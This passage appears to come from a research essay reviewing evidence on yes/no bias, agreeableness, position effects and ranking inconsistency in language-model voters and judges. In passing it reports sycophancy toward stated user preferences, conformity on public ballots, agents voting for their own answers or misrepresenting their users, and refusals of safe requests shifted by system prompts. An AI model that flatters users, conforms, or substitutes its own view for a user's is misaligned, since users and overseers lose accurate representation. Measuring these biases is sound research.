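Braun asked models about legal texts and reached the opposite conclusion. The five models first chose between two options, for example whether a sentence was a definition. They then answered "Do you agree that it is?" and "Do you disagree that it is?" about the same texts. In the table below, all three answers mean the same thing, so a consistent model would have the same figure in each column. The shares come from Braun's counts for 3,394 English questions.

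| Model | Chose the first option | "Yes" to "agree" | "No" to "disagree" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 43% |

Braun inferred a lean towards "no" because models answered "no" more often than they chose the second option. This held in all five models for the "agree" wording and in four for the "disagree" wording. But under the "disagree" wording, "no" stands for the first option, and all five models answered "no" less often than they chose that option.

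Survey researchers test for acquiescence by comparing the last two columns. On that test, four of the five models lean towards "yes" by 20 to 30 percentage points, and GPT-4o shows almost no lean. All five lean towards "yes" in the Polish data, and the German results are mixed. The drop from the first column to the second fits a lean towards "no", but the two-option question always listed the same option first, so a position effect could also explain the drop.

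Braun's data are therefore weak evidence for a lean towards "no". They aren't good evidence of agreeableness either, because some of the extra "yes" answers may come from models mishandling the word "disagree".

### "No" to both questions

The evidence for a lean towards "no" is stronger on moral questions. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with people on realistic dilemmas. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A typical model would say "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on it.

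*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the first study compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative American sample on 13 moral dilemmas. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. They also leaned towards "no" when "no" meant acting, whereas people did not. Both biases persisted in a second study with matched wordings and in a third with everyday problems from Reddit.

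The last study looked for the cause by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot leaned towards "no", but the version without that training did not. This fits poorly with the common idea that chatbot training makes models agreeable, though the training may make them agreeable in conversation and still make them say "no" to a moral question.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, followed this up with ten more recent models and 20 dilemmas. An ordinary reversed question compares two rates:

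b = p₊ − p₋

Here p₊ is how often the model backs a course of action when "yes" is the supporting answer ("Do you approve?"), and p₋ is how often it does so when "no" is the supporting answer ("Do you oppose?"). If a model says "yes" 5% of the time to each question, p₊ is 0.05, p₋ is 0.95 and b is −0.90.

This difference may arise because the model favours the word "no", favours whichever answer the prompt prints last, or dislikes affirming things. The Swiss referendums could not separate a preference for the word from a preference for its meaning. Huang separated the two by reversing the order of "yes" and "no" in the prompt, then replacing the words with neutral labels such as A and B.

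| Model, with least reasoning | Reversed-question bias b | Part due to the word | Part due to position | Lean to affirm, with A/B labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears extremely biased towards "no", but this bias disappears when the answers are letters. GPT-5.6 Luna appears almost unbiased, but with letters it strongly favours the affirmative answer, whether the question asks if it approves or if it opposes. This is close to agreeableness in the strict sense, since the model affirms both a proposal and its opposite. A pull towards the word "no" might hide this lean and explain the small b. Claude Sonnet 5 also leaned towards affirming, by about 0.3, so some recent models have a bias that a simple reversed question would miss.

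More reasoning reduced these biases but did not reliably remove them. GPT-5.6 Luna's lean fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest reasoning setting Huang tested. Across the models, the biases in yes/no answers were largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided, as the lean model predicts for options near the bar.

Huang also avoided the answer words without using a ranking. The models stated their decisions in free text, and a second model recorded which course each had chosen. The models committed to one course in 97.5% of responses, and recording models from two different companies agreed on the outcome 99.3% of the time. An approval ballot could work the same way, though a model could still sincerely praise every option.

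### Strict and lenient markers

When models give scores, a single line in the prompt can shift their bias in either direction. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in a paper also called *Beyond Consensus*, had six mostly small models score 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries from 1 to 5. In one condition, a strict judge and a lenient judge running on the same model read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own over four rounds. The table gives the average scores.

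| Marker | Essays | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 3.49 | 4.29 |
| Single judge | 3.35 | 3.94 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 3.67 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | 4.23 |
| Strict and lenient judges after debate | 2.90 | 3.83 |
| Two neutral judges after debate | 3.25 | 3.96 |

The single judges gave slightly lower scores than people did, so they showed no sign of agreeableness. The prompts encouraged lower scores to some extent. They included an instruction not to give high scores based on a general impression, and the summary prompt also specified a "strict and consistent evaluator".

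Debate between the strict and lenient judges lowered the scores further, to below the midpoint of what the two gave alone (3.15 for essays and 3.95 for summaries). When two neutral judges debated, their scores stayed close to the single judge's, so the strict role was mainly responsible for the drop, not the debate itself. Compared with the single judge, the lenient role raised the summary scores by 0.29 points and the strict role lowered them by 0.26. The strict role had a much larger effect than the lenient role only on the essays. Song and colleagues say that the lenient role had only about a tenth of the strict role's effect, but they measured both against the human scores rather than the single judge's.

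The strict role changed the level of the scores much more than their order. For essays, the rank correlation with the human scores was 0.50 with both the single judge and the strict judge. For summaries, it was 0.46 with the single judge and 0.45 with the strict judge. Neither difference was statistically significant. This pattern matches how b_i behaves in the lean model, and it is some of the best evidence that comparisons can stay reliable despite a general lean. As with the trivia judges, though, the order came from separate scores, and no model had to produce a ranking.

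### Choosing between two options

A pairwise question leaves room for agreeableness if it asks whether A is better than B, but not if it asks "A or B?", which gives the model no claim to agree with. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, comes closest to testing the first wording. He asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, asking once about each option. A model that prefers one name and has no bias toward either answer should say "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, for a "yes" rate of 50%.

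| Question | Average "yes" rate |
| --- | --- |
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% |
| The same question, after naming both options | 31% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% |

On average, then, the models showed no agreeableness when asked which name was better. When they saw both names, they often denied that either was better, which is a reasonable answer for cat names. Parikh counted refusals together with "no", so we can't conclude from the 31% that the models leaned towards "no".

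The last question resembles an approval ballot because both names can be good enough, so a "yes" rate of 71% isn't contradictory. It does show how much more readily the same models endorse an option when they don't have to place it above another.

Some individual models did contradict themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "yes" to 91% of the questions in the first wording, so it must often have called both names the better choice. Naming both options in the question lowered the rate to 56%, which removed most of the excess agreement, at least for this old model.

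Models agreed more when the user expressed a preference, which is sycophancy rather than agreeableness. When the user said "I've settled on Luna", the "yes" rate rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

None of these studies found agreeableness in a plain choice between A and B, because a model that must name one option can't endorse both. Researchers usually find a position effect in these tests. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. Swapping the two answers changed the verdict in 32.0% of pairs for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, and in 11.7% to 14.7% for four releases of MiniMax M2. The more accurate judges changed their verdicts less often, with a correlation of −0.96 across the eight.

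A flip rate doesn't show why a judge flips. A judge that always picked the first answer would flip on every pair, and one that chose at random would flip on about half of them. A rate of 32% could mean that the judge prefers one position whenever a pair is close, or that it is partly choosing at random. In either case, a program can ask for each comparison in both orders and treat a flip as a tie. This stops position from deciding the winner, but it doubles the number of questions and leaves some pairs without a winner.

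Swapping the order may not be enough if the labels also matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". Swapping also does not remove a bias towards the content of an answer, and neither does using a forced choice instead of a ranking. When Yang, Hou and Yang padded answers with harmless filler text, their measure of bias from length was 0.55 for Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

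Repeating the question helps little because copies of a model make the same mistakes. On LLMBar, the correlation between the errors of repeated votes was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for the MiniMax models. With K votes and an error correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes that would average out as much error is

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes, and five with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to 1.3. Qwen3 1.7B picked the better answer in 46.3% of pairs with one vote and 48.2% with five. Mixing different models did not make the errors independent either, so voters that all make forced choices can still share a bias.

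## How reliable full rankings from language models are

A full ranking of five options implies ten pairwise choices, and language models often change such choices when the two options are presented in the opposite order. Requiring a full ranking prevents a model from endorsing every option, but the order below first place may still mean very little. Models' first choices are fairly stable, but their lower rankings are much less so. When the list is very long, a model may return the options in the order it saw them.

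### The same four options, ranked twice

In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (October 2024), Zhao, Wang and Peng tested the basic consistency of language models' rankings. The researchers, who also compared voting rules on exam questions, gave five models 1,140 four-option questions from MMLU and checked whether the rankings met three conditions from order theory, the mathematics of rankings.

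- Asymmetry means that a voter who puts A above B doesn't also put B above A. A model fails on a pair if its choice changes when the two options swap places.
- Transitivity means that a voter's choices contain no cycles. The score measures how well a model's pairwise choices link up into a chain.
- Reversibility means that a ranking from worst to best is the exact reverse of a ranking from best to worst.

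The table gives the failure rates.

| Model | Asymmetry | Transitivity | Reversibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 23% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 27% | 4% | 70% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 17% | 3% | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 | 27% | 6% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 11% | 55% |
| Random answers | 50% | 41% | 96% |

The low rate of transitivity failures is weaker evidence of consistent preferences than it seems, because the researchers scored each presentation order separately. A model that always picked the option shown first would choose A over B, B over C and A over C in one order, and the reverse in the other. Both rankings are transitive, so the model would always pass this test despite having no preferences, though it would fail the asymmetry test on every pair.

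In the reversibility test, GPT-4o gave the same favourite in both directions on 85% of questions, the same top two on 61% and the same full order on 45%. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 61%, 37% and 28%. When the top two places match, only two options are left, and random guessing would give them the same order half the time. The five models gave them the same order 69% to 76% of the time, as a model would if it had a settled order for them in roughly 40% to 50% of cases and guessed in the rest.

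Exam questions are a harsh test of the lower places in a ranking, since a model has little reason to prefer one wrong answer to another. That may also be why Borda gained almost nothing over plurality on them. Some of the failures may be slips in which the model reverted to listing the best answer first. Rankings of policies or proposals could well be more stable. The models tested are also old now.

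Asking a model to rank the options instead of picking one can change its first choice. Four of the models put the right answer first 5 to 6 percentage points less often when ranking than when picking, while GPT-4o did so 5.6 points more often. Removing an option can also change how a model orders the others. When the researchers removed the right answer, GPT-4o's order for the three wrong ones had a similarity of 0.66 to its earlier order (1 means identical), compared with about 0.80 when they removed a wrong answer.

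More recent work on recommendation lists suggests that the problem persists. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) found that reordering the same candidates changed models' pairwise preferences and their full rankings. Giving every list position a more equal chance of a high rank did not necessarily make the rankings consistent.

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), model judges produced 15,000 rankings of five responses each. On average, the judges showed almost no preference for any position in the list. The correlation between a response's position and its final rank was 0.047, and each position produced the top-ranked response between 18% and 22% of the time. But judges who ranked at random would produce similar figures, so a designer also needs to shuffle the list and ask the same voter again.

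### Several orderings in one model

Contradictory answers can arise when a model switches between several coherent orderings, so they aren't necessarily noise.

| Ordering | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Most common answer | A | B | C |

The model's most common answers form a cycle, even though no single ordering contains one. Condorcet described this voting paradox for groups of people in 1785, but here it arises from the answers of a single model.

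*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested this idea on seven models. Each compared every pair among 50 jokes (which is funnier?), 50 people in the path of a driverless car (who should be sacrificed?), 50 American cities (which has more people?) and 50 isotopes (which has the longer half-life?). The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt, and labeled the options with random letters.

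The researchers first checked whether one ordering plus random noise could explain the answers. If so, a model that chose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. The models fell short of this standard by more than noise would produce, even within a single wording and presentation order. The average shortfall beyond noise ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the driverless-car dilemmas.

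Their alternative builds on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a strength θ and predicts that option i beats option j with probability σ(θ_i − θ_j). The function σ turns any number into a probability, with equal strengths giving one half. The new model mixes up to five such orderings:

P(i beats j) = Σ π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)]

Here π_k is the share of answers that come from ordering k, and α_k is how often the model answers at random instead of following that ordering.

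A model with more parameters will always fit the data it was trained on better, so the researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their answers. In most cases the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single ordering. It helped most on the driverless-car dilemmas and the half-lives, and little or not at all on jokes and cities. The paper attributes the small gains to those two tasks needing only about one ordering, but it estimates more than one for five of the seven language models on jokes.

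On the driverless-car dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for people. The effective number is calculated from entropy, like the equivalent number of policies in the Chicago study. The main human ordering, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protects law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives, so an average over the two would describe neither group well.

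A model can also appear to have several orderings because it is confused. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest American city, third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. The mixture also does not explain every contradiction. OLMo 3 7B exceeded the noise standard by 7.7 points on half-lives, yet the fitted mixture gave it only one ordering. Estimates near five orderings are less reliable, because five was the maximum and the method was less accurate there on simulated data.

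If a model has several orderings and follows one of them each time it votes, a single full ranking will look fully coherent, with no sign of the others. Ballots from the same model could then disagree even though each accurately reflects one of its orderings. The study doesn't show whether this happens, because the models answered questions about each pair separately and never wrote a full ranking.

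### Long lists and the donkey vote

Ranking failures are easier to see when the list is long. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) needed 100 simulated voters to rank 100 statements on political topics such as abortion law. Each voter was GPT-5 mini with a different persona. When asked for the whole ranking at once, models often returned the same kind of default order regardless of persona, such as the order shown or its reverse. Chooi and colleagues call these rankings "degenerate" and found that they were frequent even with the most capable models then available.

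They considered three alternatives to this direct method. In pairwise comparison, the model repeatedly chooses between two statements until a program can sort the full list. This takes about m log₂ m choices for m statements, or roughly 660 for 100 statements. In scoring, the model gives each statement a number, and a program sorts the statements by number. In the top-K/bottom-K method, the model lists its ten favourite and ten least favourite statements in order, then repeats this with the remaining 80, for five rounds in total.

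| Method | Reasoning setting | Calls for 100 voters | Different rankings | Correlation with order shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | Not given | 100 | Often degenerate | Not given |
| Pairwise | Not tested | About 66,000 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Scoring | Minimal | 178 | 99 of 100 | −0.126 |
| Scoring | Low | 100 | 100 of 100 | −0.987 |
| Scoring | Medium | About 100 | 98 of 100 | −0.952 |
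| Top-K/bottom-K | Minimal | 1,307 | 79 of 100 | 0.029 |
| Top-K/bottom-K | Low | 567 | 98 of 100 | 0.043 |
| Top-K/bottom-K | Medium | About 500 | 100 of 100 | 0.033 |

The researchers ruled out pairwise comparison because it would have cost about $8.25 per set of 100 voters and $1,485 for the whole experiment. They chose top-K/bottom-K with low reasoning, which needs more than five times as many calls as scoring but less than a hundredth as many as pairwise comparison.

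In the scoring results with low reasoning, the correlation of −0.987 means that nearly every ranking was the list in reverse with a few small changes. This is easy to miss because those changes made all 100 voters' rankings different. The problem was worse with more reasoning than with minimal reasoning. Perhaps the models avoided repeating a score by counting upwards as they went down the list. Whatever the cause, asking for ratings instead of rankings would not protect a long ballot from arbitrary order.

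The top-K/bottom-K prompt also included an instruction not to copy the order shown, which may partly explain its success. A low correlation with that order doesn't prove that a ranking reflects preferences, for the same reason as with the model judges. The correlation of 0.80 between the rankings from low and medium reasoning is better evidence.

These rankings also contained useful information below first place. Chooi and colleagues wanted a statement that no sizeable group would reject. Under their standard, a group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if there is a set of more than 70% of the statements that every member prefers to it. The critical epsilon is the extra margin a statement needs before no group can block it, so 0 is best. The researchers picked winners from samples of 20 voters and 20 statements, then tested them against all 100 voters and 100 statements. On abortion,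 the average critical epsilon was 0.0075 for Borda winners, 0.0865 for plurality winners and 0.0609 for statements picked at random.

Plurality did worse than a random pick on all six topics. It counts only first places, so it can favor a statement that many people rank first but many others rank near the bottom. Lower places therefore matter more in a search for common ground than on an exam question with one right answer. However, the test used the simulated voters' own rankings, so it can't show whether real people with those personas would agree.

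Australians call a ballot that follows the printed order a donkey vote. Voting is compulsory, and voters for the lower house must number every candidate, so people with no opinion can satisfy the law by numbering down the page. In *Are ballot order effects heterogeneous?*, King and Leigh (2009) estimated how a candidate's position on the ballot affected the first-preference vote in 1,187 federal contests between 1984 and 2004. The news site Crikey gives their headline estimate of the donkey vote as 1%, but adds that a smaller number might be more accurate.

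A direct count of ballots from the 2016 Australian Senate election gives an even lower rate of 0.15%, or 20,553 donkey votes among 13.8 million ballots. *Donkey votes*, the web page that tabulates them, counts a ballot as a donkey vote if it numbers at least four parties in printed order. Senate voters could leave some parties unranked, so they had less need to fill in places arbitrarily. The rate also varied by party, and donkey votes made up 15% of the Australian Cyclists Party's first preferences.

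Both figures probably understate how often lower places are arbitrary, because the Senate count misses voters who pick a real favourite and then number everyone else down the page, and those voters don't help the candidate listed first. Still, people seem to do far better than the models did with 100 statements. The comparison is unfair to the models, because the contests that King and Leigh studied averaged about six candidates. Australian voters can also copy a party's recommended order from a leaflet, whereas the only ready-made order in a model's prompt is usually the list itself.

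Tasmania rotates the order of names on its state ballots, so donkey votes spread across the candidates. Shuffling the list for each model voter works the same way, but it can't supply the missing preferences.

### Agents that rank statements for people

On Habermolt, the platform that Low and colleagues built, each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views and writes a short opinion on each topic it joins. It can also add its own consensus statement to the pool that the agents rank.

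Some positions in these rankings come from the software rather than the agents. When a new statement arrives, the platform inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking, and agents can move it later. If the number of old statements is even, each ballot starts with half of them above the new one, so at least one old statement must rank above it on at least half of the ballots. This makes the default fairly safe, because the new statement can't beat every rival head to head until agents move it. However, Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking per agent in each deliberation, which suggests that agents rarely, if ever, revised their rankings.

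The agents' own choices may not reflect their users either. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone resembled each other more (an average cosine similarity of 0.745) than opinions they wrote after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. An agent that falls back on the model's usual view when it writes an opinion may well do the same when it ranks, and its ranking would then match the model's view but misrepresent the user's.

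Low and colleagues also counted the same rankings with a Bradley–Terry model, which breaks each ranking into pairwise results, gives each statement the strength that best fits those results, and picks the strongest statement. With complete rankings, every pair appears equally often, so ordering statements by strength is the same as ordering them by total pairwise wins. Borda also orders them by pairwise wins, so the two methods pick the same winner.

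Suppose three agents rank the statements A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Schulze picks A, which beats each rival by 3 to 2. Bradley–Terry picks B, which wins 7 of its 10 pairings, while A wins 6. If the two B supporters had put A second instead of last, A would have won 8 pairings and both methods would have picked it. If those two agents have no view on A versus C and rank them in the order they were listed, that order decides the Bradley–Terry winner. Schulze picks A either way here, although lower places can change its winner in closer contests.

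To see what the voting achieved, the researchers compared its winners with statements that a single model wrote after reading all the opinions. They used ten deliberations, two judge models and two measures:

- Representativeness is how often a statement beats the single model's basic version from an agent's point of view. For each agent, the judge reads the user's profile and opinion and compares the two statements in both orders. Only verdicts that stay the same count. The basic version scores 0.50 by definition.
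- Actionability is a score from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for text that reads like drafted law.

In the table, the figure from GPT-5.4 mini comes first and the one from Claude Haiku 4.5 second.

| Method | Representativeness | Actionability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents write and rank, Schulze | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Agents write and rank, Bradley–Terry | 0.57 / 0.88 | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| Single model, basic prompt | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
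| Single model, told to be specific | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One model writes 15 statements, agents rank, Bradley–Terry | 0.24 / 0.36 | 2.3 / 1.8 |

Low and colleagues conclude that representativeness and actionability trade off, and that agents don't recognise the specific statement as their own. These conclusions depend heavily on which model judges the statements. GPT-5.4 mini preferred the specific statement to the basic one only 26% of the time, but Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred it 87% of the time, close to the rate for the Bradley–Terry winner. Judged by Claude, a single model with a better prompt added much more practical detail with little loss of representativeness.

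In the last row, agents also submitted full rankings, but of statements that one model had written, and the winner did worse than the basic statement, which involved no vote. Full rankings alone therefore can't explain Habermolt's high representativeness. Habermolt's pool of statements, which agents wrote over several weeks, probably matters more. No version used approval ballots, so the comparison can't show whether rankings reduced agreeableness.

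### Copying a known ranking

A cleaner test would give a model a ranking and check whether it submits that ranking faithfully. The benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues could do this, but they have so far published only its design and some calculated baselines, with no results from language models on either type of ballot.

The benchmark contains 600 small elections with five voters and three to five options. The model receives its assigned preferences, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-break. The prompt tells it to vote sincerely, get the best winner it can, keep in mind that honesty matters, or act as an expert in voting theory. A program tries every possible ballot to check whether an insincere one would get the model a better winner, which is the case in half of the elections. In the other half, any valid ballot that differs from the sincere one counts as a "false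 manipulation". A voter that picked ballots at random would cast a false manipulation in 93% of those elections.

The benchmark would be a useful check on the lower places of ranked ballots. The model has to submit a complete ranking even under plurality, so swapping the last two options counts as insincere although it can't affect the result. The benchmark would detect this careless ranking but label it as manipulation.

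The benchmark counts an approval ballot as sincere only if it approves exactly the top half of the ranking, which leaves no room for a model to show agreeableness by approving more options. The prompts don't mention this rule. A model that approves only its favourite and a model that approves everything would both count as insincere, though the first is strict and the second may be agreeable. If models fail more often on approval ballots, it could be only because they had to guess the cut-off, whereas they can copy the answer for a ranked ballot from the prompt.

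### Arbitrary order in place of blanket approval

Arbitrary lower places in a ranking can overrule a majority even when every voter's first choice is real. Suppose three voters choose among four options. Two want A, one wants B, and none has a view on the rest. On single-choice ballots, A wins 2 to 1. On approval ballots, A also wins if each voter approves only its favourite, but all four options tie if everyone approves everything.

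Suppose the same voters rank all four options and fill the lower places at random. Under Borda, A wins outright in 22 of 27 cases (81%), ties for first place in 4 and loses to B in 1. If they instead fill those places in the order B, C, D, A, then B wins every time, by 7 points to 6.

The damage depends on how the ballots are counted. Schulze and instant runoff would both elect A in all of these cases, because a majority ranks A first. They offer less protection when no option has a majority of first places, because the lower places then decide the winner, and models are least consistent in those places.

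## What it would take to measure the bias

A voter that approves 86% of its options may be agreeable, or it may have seen mostly good options. We can't tell which from the approval count alone, so a test of agreeableness needs options that the experimenter knows to be good or bad. It also needs separate measures of how well the voter tells good options from bad ones and how readily it says yes. Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, provides both measures.

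### Discernment and the cut-off

Let H be the share of good options that a voter approves and F the share of bad ones. The distance d calculated earlier for the judges of programming feedback, z(H) − z(F), is what the theory calls sensitivity, or d′. It measures discernment. The theory's second measure, the criterion c, locates the voter's cut-off:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The criterion is zero when the cut-off lies halfway between the average good option and the average bad one, and negative when the voter leans towards approval.

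Suppose a voter approves 96% of good options and 75% of bad ones, roughly the rates of a typical judge in the study by Jain and colleagues. Its d′ is again 1.08, and its c is −½(1.75 + 0.67) = −1.21. A voter with the same d′ and a c of zero would approve 70.5% of good options and 29.5% of bad ones. If both voters judge each option independently, they would behave as follows on a ballot with one good option and two bad ones:

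| Behaviour | c = −1.21 | c = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approves all three options | 54% | 6% |
| Approves only the good option | 6% | 35% |
| Approves nothing | Under 1% | 15% |
| Would rank the good option first | 66% | 66% |

As the last row shows, an experimenter who collected only rankings would have no way to tell these voters apart.

Approval counts are misleading because they mix d′, c and the quality of the list. Three very different voters can all approve about 86% of their options:

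| Voter | Good options on the list | Approves good | Approves bad | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeable | 50% | 96% | 75% | 1.08 | −1.21 |
| Undiscerning | Any share | 86% | 86% | 0 | −1.08 |
| Discerning and neutral | 87.5% | 98% | 2% | 4 | 0 |

Ties are no better as a measure. Debating agents that write the same answer will tie however carefully they vote, and ties can also come from agents favoring their own answers, which is the opposite of agreeableness. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four different models answered difficult science questions and each voted for one answer. When the agents could see which model had written each answer, the share of votes without a majority rose from 14.1% to 23.2%. At least two agents had voted for themselves in 43 of the 46 deadlocks that occurred when authorship was visible.

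Sensitivity and criterion can change separately in language models. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained four models to imitate copies of themselves that the researchers had pushed towards acting. The training shifted the criterion towards "yes" with no significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy generally rose on tests where a model had been too cautious and fell where it had been too willing. The same method might make an agreeable voter stricter without changing the ballot, though nobody seems to have tried this.

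### Four cautions about the numbers

c depends on how bad the bad options are. Suppose a voter's judgements vary with a standard deviation of 1, good options average 2 on its scale, and its cut-off is 0.8. If bad options average 0, the midpoint between the two averages is 1 and c is −0.2, a slight lean towards approval. If the bad options are replaced with worse ones that average −2, the midpoint drops to 0 and the same voter has a c of +0.8, which looks strict. Comparing c between ballots therefore requires the same options on each.

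Dong and colleagues avoid this problem with a graded scale. They asked 44 open models whether using a tool was wise, for example a humidifier in a very dry or a dangerously wet room. A fixed rule scored how much each action would help. Of the 21 models whose cut-off for saying "yes" was well measured, 18 said "yes" too seldom. This is evidence against a general lean towards assent, at least on practical questions. But the models' cut-offs here were uncorrelated (−0.01) with their cut-offs on When2Call, a test of when to call a software tool, so experimenters will have to use ballots to test how a model fills them in.

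The criterion also reflects any preference for a particular answer word. Dong and colleagues reversed the question ("Is using the tool a mistake?") and found that the apparent caution of 4 out of 16 models was mostly a preference for "No". The other 12 remained cautious.

The formula for d′ assumes that the voter's scores vary equally for good and bad options. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption with three small models on factual questions, using the probability a model gave its answer as the score. The scores varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones in all 42 conditions. Suppose the agreeable voter's scores were as unequal as those of the two models trained to follow instructions (a slope of about 0.6). If the voter became strict enough to approve only 30% of bad options, it would still approve about 85% of good ones, and the formula would give a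 d′ of 1.56 instead of 1.08. A ballot that only made voters stricter would therefore appear to improve their judgement. Also asking voters to rate each option would help, because each point on the scale acts as a separate cut-off.

A lean towards one answer can't explain why a voter would prefer bad options to good ones. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a pilot test in which four commercial models judged whether a person or an AI had written short German chat messages. All four leaned strongly towards "human", and none labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI. Their confidence ratings differed more. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a random AI message a higher AI rating than a random human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. GPT-5.4-mini did so only 20% to 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Asking for a ranking might recover Claude Opus's ability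 to tell the messages apart, but GPT-5.4-mini would probably rank them backwards.

### Conformity, list order and roles

Even measuring c well would not show where the lean comes from. Some of it may be conformity. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) told six models that they were in a meeting of 20 that had to choose whether to display an apple or a banana. The researchers gave the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that other members wanted the other fruit. They then added a single sentence describing the ballot as either secret or open to everyone by name.

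Four of the six models switched to the group's choice more often when the ballot was public. GPT-5.1 did so only if the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review or that the same team would keep working together. Llama 3.1 8B never conformed, even when the others had inspected the room and so might have had better information.

Neither fruit is correct, so the extra switching on public ballots can't be an attempt to find the right answer. It happened on a ballot that allowed only one choice, so preventing voters from endorsing everything doesn't prevent conformity, and requiring a full ranking presumably wouldn't either. On an approval ballot, conformity could be mistaken for agreeableness, because a voter could keep its own favourite and add the group's.

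Running totals can have a similar effect. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, the answer that received the first vote won 54.1% of the time when votes were hidden and 67.8% when agents could see the votes already cast. Some agents cited the majority as a reason for their vote. Following the majority may sometimes have been sensible, since agents could also read earlier voters' reasons.

A bias toward the first option is harder to separate from a bias toward assent when "approve" is usually listed first. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, studied 127,281 proposals in online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. These voters were mostly people, not language models. On ballots with two or three choices, 44% of first-listed choices expressed approval, compared with about 1% of later ones.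 The first choice received 74% of the voting power on these ballots, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether voters favoured the first position or approval.

Balietti and colleagues used a regression to estimate each effect with the others held fixed. An approving choice gained 27.1 percentage points, and being first instead of second added 7.7. The choice that the proposal's author had voted for gained the most, 58.8 points. Among proposals on which the author had voted, the approval advantage shrank to 7.7 points. Even that may reflect the quality of the proposals, because communities often discuss proposals and drop weak ones before the vote. An experiment with models can avoid these confounds by randomising the order and hiding who proposed what.

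A role instruction can also shift the cut-off. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). They counted each refusal as a "yes". The average c was 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, going from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. Effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent.

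More specific prompts also made models more likely to refuse, but did not reliably help them tell the requests apart. Similarly, telling voters to "be critical" may only make them stricter. The results for the three newest commercial models are rough, because each answered no more than 30 requests.

In the debates that produced the failed approval votes, Kaesberg kept each agent in its persona when it voted. An agent playing a supportive colleague might approve more options than an agent playing an auditor, so the experiment can't show how the model would vote without a role.

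### A proposed experiment

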